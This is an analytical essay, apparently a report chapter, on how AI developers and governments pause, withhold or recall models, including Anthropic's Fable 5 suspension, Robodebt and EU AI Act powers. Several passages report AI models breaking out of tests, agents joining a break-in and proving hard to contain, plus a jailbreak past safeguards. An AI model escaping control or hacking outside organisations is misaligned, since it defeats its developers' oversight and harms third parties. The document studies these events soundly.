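The leading developers have published rules for when they would halt work on a dangerous model. In 2025 and 2026 these rules came to depend more openly on what rivals do.

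In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed an earlier promise to pause development if it discovered certain dangerous capabilities. It would still delay a model that might pose catastrophic risks, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

This makes some sense. If Anthropic is well ahead, it can stop for a while without handing the lead to a less careful company. If it is level with a rival, stopping may only change which company releases a dangerous model first. But when two developers are level, neither has a significant lead, so a rule like this would let both continue, which is the worst joint outcome in the table. Anthropic also has to judge its own lead without seeing its rivals' unreleased models. In August, it did not publicly rely on this clause, arguing instead that its safeguards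 made a pause unnecessary.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall danger. This is stricter than a test based only on who is ahead, because OpenAI would have to defend the change publicly. However, one developer's careless release could still lead to looser rules at another company.

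The same framework committed OpenAI to pausing development of a model that reached its "Critical" level of risk, so that it could work out safeguards. Astra was the first test of this commitment. On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had Critical hacking abilities and slowed its work on it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level but that its safeguards were good enough for release. The commitment delayed a valuable product by a few weeks, but OpenAI itself decided when the danger was serious enough to slow down and when it had done enough to continue.

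OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would move the decision to an earlier stage and require the company to justify continuing, whereas under most current rules whoever wants to stop has to justify stopping.

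Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, provided for pausing development or deployment, or taking other precautions, if a model reached a danger threshold before safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, the company added that some safeguards do much less good unless every developer adopts them, so its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same.

A promise that depends on what rivals do can support cooperation, as in the repeated version of the payoff table, where A pauses for as long as B does. But these clauses mostly allow a developer to relax when others are careless, without obliging it to pause when others pause. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies could have avoided the race by pushing to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

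### Models held back from release

A developer can also decline to release a model and go on using it. The developer gives up sales but keeps much of the model's value for research, so this hurts its competitive position less than halting would. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased system it called "Model 2", which its staff were using heavily for coding, agent work and producing data. The company had no plans to release it and told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it never intends to sell (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

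Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that by November many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the report, which drew on more than two dozen sources, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

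OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more time for security.

Anthropic's point is strong, and the Hugging Face incident supports it, because OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse by customers. It protects much less against a model that acts against its developer's wishes, especially if staff give the model more and more of their own work. Withholding also makes it harder for rivals to tell whether a company is showing restraint, because a company that has released nothing for months may have paused or may be using a much better model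 to build the next one.

The sources in Mills's report were anonymous, and people worried about safety are probably more likely to talk to a journalist. But both companies' replies are consistent with the sources' account, and neither company claimed that its strongest models were ready for release. If the account is right, developers are now holding back models that would presumably sell very well. That is evidence against the view that competition always overrides safety concerns, though some employees told Mills they feared that executives would eventually choose profits over safety.

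### Predictions that developers would carry on

Some researchers had expected developers to keep using a model even after catching it misbehaving. In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, imagined a company that depends on its model for research and catches it trying to escape. He doubted that the company would stop using it, because its staff could dispute how much a single attempt proved, the model would be extremely valuable, and competitors would be close behind.

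*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, includes a similar decision. A fictional company, OpenBrain, finds evidence that its best model is working against it, while a Chinese rival is only about two months behind. In one ending, which is a disaster for humanity, a committee of company leaders and government officials votes to keep using the model after some quick fixes. In the other, the committee votes to slow down.

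In July 2026, OpenAI acted more drastically than Shlegeris expected. After catching a model breaking out of a test, it locked away the weights and stopped work on everything derived from that model. It then delayed other models while its main rival carried on. Shlegeris's own organisation, Redwood Research, was one of two outside groups that investigated the agents' behaviour.

But this case was much easier than the ones he and *AI 2027* describe. OpenAI did not depend on the research model, which only a few of its staff used. Nobody could dismiss the evidence as ambiguous either, because the victim was another company that had already announced a break-in. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's evidence is circumstantial and concerns the model that does most of the company's research.

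Sol's case is closer to the predictions, since OpenAI kept it in service after its agents had taken part in a break-in. But Sol's safeguards gave OpenAI a defensible reason to keep it, whereas Shlegeris was writing about a model that its developer had strong grounds to distrust. The June decision to let the test run continue also looks like what he predicted, except that the staff who made it did not understand how serious the problem was.

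The predictions therefore remain largely untested, because they concern a model that is both valuable to its developer and clearly dangerous, and OpenAI's two models each had only one of these traits. The strongest internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic may soon provide a test. If one of them did a large share of a company's research and then tried to escape, the company could go back to an older model in a few hours, but it would lose much of its research speed while its rivals kept theirs.

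### Pausing together

If pausing puts a developer at a disadvantage because it pauses alone, the obvious remedy is for developers to pause together. When OpenAI announced its pause, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that work should begin on tools to coordinate such slowdowns between companies and between countries, as Forlini reported. By then, the leading companies had signed a public letter on pacing the frontier. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, with Anthropic's support, had asked the US government to help develop such tools, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

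People mean different things by pacing. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that developers should give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety, and that pacing does not mean a delay of fixed length. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* that a temporary pause by one company would not be enough and that governments should stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems.

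In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which AI developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, who would pause related work. They would all study the problem and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement among the developers, a single auditor that tests everyone's models, or law.

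Each company gains 3 points in the payoff table by carrying on. Public pressure would have to outweigh that gain to change a company's decision, and the public can't easily see a training run. A contract penalty or fine of more than 3 points would change the decision. An auditor with access to each company's computers could also help companies notice sooner when one of them has stopped pausing, which makes it easier to keep a promise to pause only while others do.

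Antitrust law is the main obstacle to a private agreement. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise by the biggest AI companies to delay their next models would look a lot like an agreement to restrict output, which courts usually condemn without looking closely at the motives. Safety is not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that bidding on price would lead to dangerous buildings.

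A company can lawfully decide on its own to pause, announce its reasons, and hope that others follow, provided they haven't agreed on it. Sharing information about a particular danger is legally safer for companies than agreeing on a release date. They can also generally ask the government together for rules that would bind them all, which is much less risky than agreeing among themselves to slow down. People who distrust the companies reasonably worry that, under a wider exemption, firms could use meetings about slowing down to keep prices up or shut out newcomers.

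A legal duty to pause would avoid this difficulty, because developers would be obeying a rule rather than an agreement among themselves. The duty would have to cover every company that could take their customers. In the payoff table, A and B each lose 1 by pausing together. If a third developer outside the rule took another 5 from each of them during the pause, each would end up at −6, the same as if neither had paused.

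## Withdrawals forced by courts, regulators and public pressure

A court, a regulator or an angry public can force a principal to withdraw an agent it would rather keep. These outsiders don't bear the losses from a recall, so they may ask for one on weaker evidence. Suppose an agent could do 100 units of harm, 20 of which would fall on its owner, and the owner would lose 10 units by recalling it. If the substitute is harmless, the owner gains from a recall only when the chance of harm is above 50 per cent. Someone who counted everybody's losses would want a recall above 10 per cent, and a regulator that ignored the owner's losses from the recall would want one on almost any suspicion.

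### Who started the withdrawals on record

Two groups of researchers have collected cases of organisations giving up automated systems. Most of these systems scored or sorted people and were much simpler than today's agents, but their owners faced a similar decision.

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, looked for systems that governments had cancelled or paused. In 2020 they asked experts in several countries for examples and searched news reports and official documents. They found 61 cases in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. They then studied 12 in detail and interviewed 23 people. The table shows the factors that influenced the 61 decisions.

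| Factor | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company stopped offering the system | 3 |

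The categories overlap, with an average of about 2.4 factors per system. The most common factor came from inside government, but these counts can't show who acted first. An agency may start to doubt a system because a newspaper has just reported that it doesn't work. "Legal action" includes city council bans on facial recognition or predictive policing, which make up nine of the 19 cases.

Of the 61 cases, 18 were bans or moratoriums that officials seem to have imposed before using the technology, and three were systems that never got past development, so these were not recalls. Governments cancelled nine systems after a pilot and 31 after putting them into use. Of those 31 cancellations, 18 resulted from a government review or a legal challenge, and 17 involved critical media coverage. Outside scrutiny therefore probably played a part in most of the true recalls, although some reviewers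 belonged to the same government as the agency they were reviewing.

Owners sometimes withdrew systems without a scandal. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited independent researchers to review a predictive policing system it was trying out, and their findings contributed to its decision to drop the system.

In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 systems, some of them commercial, that critics wanted withdrawn. They drew on three databases of AI incidents and other sources, and built a timeline of each dispute from public documents. Owners had abandoned 24 of the systems and were still using the other 16.

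Most of the 24 owners made the decision without being forced by a court or regulator. But the researchers were studying campaigns against algorithms, so critics had usually started the process. Oregon's human services department, for example, had spent four years on a tool for predicting child maltreatment. It decided to stop two weeks after the Associated Press published a critical story and a US senator contacted the department.

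Forcing a withdrawal through legal action took much longer, often several years. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that disabled people received. One of them asked the state to turn it off and return to human assessments, but the state used it for three years, until a court ruled against it. In Idaho, lawyers spent 2,000 hours, and more than $40,000 on expert advice, to win a settlement over a similar system.

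Johnson and colleagues found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than algorithms that other work depended on. After courts ruled against benefits algorithms, officials had to train human assessors in a hurry. This fits the idea that integration cost (I) delays recall. The researchers also found that consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that organisations used on other people. Consumers usually know they are using a product and can complain about it, whereas a benefits claimant may not know an algorithm exists.

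### The systems missing from both studies

Neither study can show how often owners withdraw faulty systems. Redden and colleagues looked only at cancellations and pauses, so systems that governments kept are missing. Johnson and colleagues included 16 systems still in use, but only ones that had attracted critics. They also chose cases with plenty of public documents, and counted a product as abandoned if even one of its customers had dropped it. The 24 systems out of 40 that they counted as abandoned therefore don't give a success rate for campaigns.

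Quiet withdrawals are missing from these studies too, as they are from the record of colonial officers. Outsiders probably look more important in the studies than they are, because their campaigns leave a public record. Civil society criticism played a part in 43 per cent of the cancellations that Redden and colleagues found. If the same governments had dropped another hundred systems without anyone outside noticing, the true figure would be 16 per cent.

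### Robodebt

Australia's government kept its harmful Robodebt scheme long after it had been warned about it. From 2016, the government used automated checks to find people it thought it had overpaid in benefits. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared it with the income they had reported each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. The system would average their income to A$1,000 a fortnight and flag them for possibly hiding income while on benefits. Redden and colleagues point out that people flagged this way had to prove they did not owe the money.

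The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the Australian government, published a critical report in April 2017. In June a Senate committee recommended putting the scheme on hold until it treated people fairly. But the government continued it for about two and a half years after the Ombudsman's report. In November 2019 it stopped raising debts from averaged income alone and conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was invalid. Redden and colleagues conclude that reviews, press coverage and legal challenges had made the damage to people's lives clear well before the scheme ended.

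Disavowal cost (D) was probably a large part of the problem. If the method was unlawful, so were the debts it had already produced, and in 2020 the government promised to repay about A$720 million. Although each month of delay added debts that the government might have to repay, it would also have made the fault harder to admit for a minister who hoped never to have to.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

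In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, about a day after hearing of a possible fault. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They were built on the same underlying model, which was unusually good at hacking. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

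On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

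The models remained available after that deadline. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred any foreign national from using either model without a licence. The rule applied both inside the United States and abroad, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off Americans too because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The order took effect immediately, so the company had no time to develop one.

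Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running, so for many customers the suspension worked like a rollback, though not a painless one. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, guidance for businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to find every tool that might call the suspended models, including any set to adopt the latest model automatically. They also had to consider whether their contracts, data rules and testing procedures allowed them to send the work to another model. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that a British MP said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable. No public estimate of the total cost seems to exist.

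Withdrawing Fable would probably have been much more disruptive a year later. It had been available for only three days, so few customers could have built much around it. Its withdrawal, like those of Tay and Galactica, is therefore a weak precedent for withdrawing an established model. The Pentagon, which had used Claude for over a year, took much longer to remove it.

### The government's account and the company's

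David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who defended the order, said officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. A senior official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after officials had begged the company for hours to work with them, as IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that the government based the decision on its evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026).

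Anthropic gave a quite different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. By its account, the technique it knew of mainly involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but every other model Anthropic later tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

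Some outside experts agreed with the company. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what was in it. Nearly 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions.

In both accounts, officials wanted Fable withdrawn and Anthropic did not withdraw it voluntarily. The accounts differ on what officials told the company and how much the jailbreak mattered. How much it mattered depends partly on q, the risk from the substitute in the decision rule. If an attacker could get the same help from Opus 4.8, withdrawing Fable prevented almost no harm.

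Officials thought the Mythos models were more dangerous than anything else on the market, so they may have worried that a small gap in the safeguards would lead to a larger one. Anthropic's tests could not rule that out, because they covered only the reported technique. But the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added a safeguard aimed mainly at that technique, which suggests officials did not think the model was too dangerous to sell. The dispute also led Anthropic to promise officials earlier access to future models and more help with testing.

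Some suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for its earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Sacks denied any connection. But Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove the company (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

### Bringing the models back

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the order, and to the big cloud platforms soon after.

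Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. According to Anthropic, it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. When it blocks a request, it sends the user to Opus 4.8 instead. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users were complaining that Fable restricted coding tasks and refused basic questions about biology. The withdrawal was reversible, but the model customers got back was slightly less useful.

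The suspension shows that a developer can withdraw a model worldwide in under five hours and restore it within weeks, but not that it would choose to. Anthropic could have switched Fable off at any time that Friday, with Opus 4.8 ready to take over, but having an easy replacement did not make it willing to act before a legal order. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access.

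Anthropic's refusal may still have been reasonable. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak added almost no danger, keeping the model was the correct choice under the decision rule. The case is therefore little evidence of what a developer would do with a model it believed was dangerous.

A legal order also reduces one cost of recall, D, because the developer can obey without admitting a fault. Anthropic withdrew Fable while publicly insisting that the government was wrong and calling the dispute a misunderstanding. But this order did not reduce the competitive cost (C), because it applied to only one company, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. An order covering every comparable model would have spared Anthropic some of that loss but disrupted customers much more.

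### Powers to order a recall in the United States and the EU

The American government used a power designed for other purposes. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was plausible but doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software online, and in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend it to remote access. Kessler acknowledged that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, but said the rules did not require it.

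The EU's AI Act gives regulators more explicit powers. These powers differ between general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and AI systems built for a particular use.

The European Union's *Article 93 Power to request measures* (2024) lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also ask for milder measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern. In such an evaluation, the Commission's AI Office can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

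The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests any measure. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the European Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to begin with technical discussions.

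For most AI systems, national authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and Article 79 gives the company at most 15 working days to comply. Article 20 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to act on their own initiative if they find that a system doesn't comply. But the EU has postponed the main high-risk rules until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Authorities can already enforce the Act's bans on certain harmful systems. Since 2 December 2026, these have included systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

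There is no public sign that the Commission has yet used Article 93 to remove a model. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews reported uncertainty about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers disputed the Act's reach.

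The problem is partly practical. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was never on the market, so an order to take it off the market would have achieved nothing.

In late November the Commission was still asking the two companies for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to be ready to go as far as removing models from the market.

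### Do sanctions work like the threat of war?

Anderson found that colonial governments rejected their officers' conquests mainly when keeping them risked war or economic isolation. Sanctions and lawsuits might likewise make it riskier for AI owners to keep an agent than to give it up.

In the colonial cases, fear alone often led to withdrawal. France gave back Tonkin in 1873 without Germany or Britain having to attack. If sanctions worked the same way, owners would withdraw agents before anyone ordered them to. Oregon's department arguably did this, since it acted soon after a senator started asking questions. But Anthropic kept Fable running through hours of pressure and a 90-minute ultimatum, and Australia kept Robodebt running through two critical reports.

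The threat may be more credible now. Kessler told Congress that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they bypass the government's new process for sharing models before release. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in July only after a preview that the government had required. But so far the threat seems to have changed how developers release models more than when they recall them.

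Liability is usually a weaker threat than war, because owners pay for only part of the harm. After the Arkansas case, the state paid $460,000 to three people whose care it had cut. Hundreds of others got nothing, and the company that supplied the algorithm paid none of the settlement. If 300 people had suffered equally, the state would have paid for 1 per cent of the harm. At that rate, an owner has little financial reason to withdraw even a very harmful system.

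It also matters who objects. The ministers Anderson studied feared other great powers much more than the people whose land their officers had taken. AI owners seem to face a similar imbalance. Disabled people in Arkansas needed three years and a court ruling to stop an algorithm, while Amazon's report led to the withdrawal of two models in about a day. National security powers work faster than benefits law whoever complains, so this comparison exaggerates how much the objector matters. But it fits the finding that owners gave up consumer products sooner than systems used on people with less power to object.

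The two kinds of pressure also lead owners to give up different things. A foreign power usually wanted the territory back and cared less about the officer, so a government could return the land and keep him. AI owners more often remove the agent and keep the results. Johnson and colleagues found that most owners who abandoned an algorithm already in use left its past decisions in place. Employers, for example, did not reconsider job applicants the algorithm had rejected.

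The EU's new powers could provide a better test of whether the threat of sanctions is enough to make developers withdraw models. If it is, withdrawals are likely to start during structured dialogues, before the Commission uses Article 93. Outsiders may find these withdrawals hard to detect if developers present them as routine upgrades.
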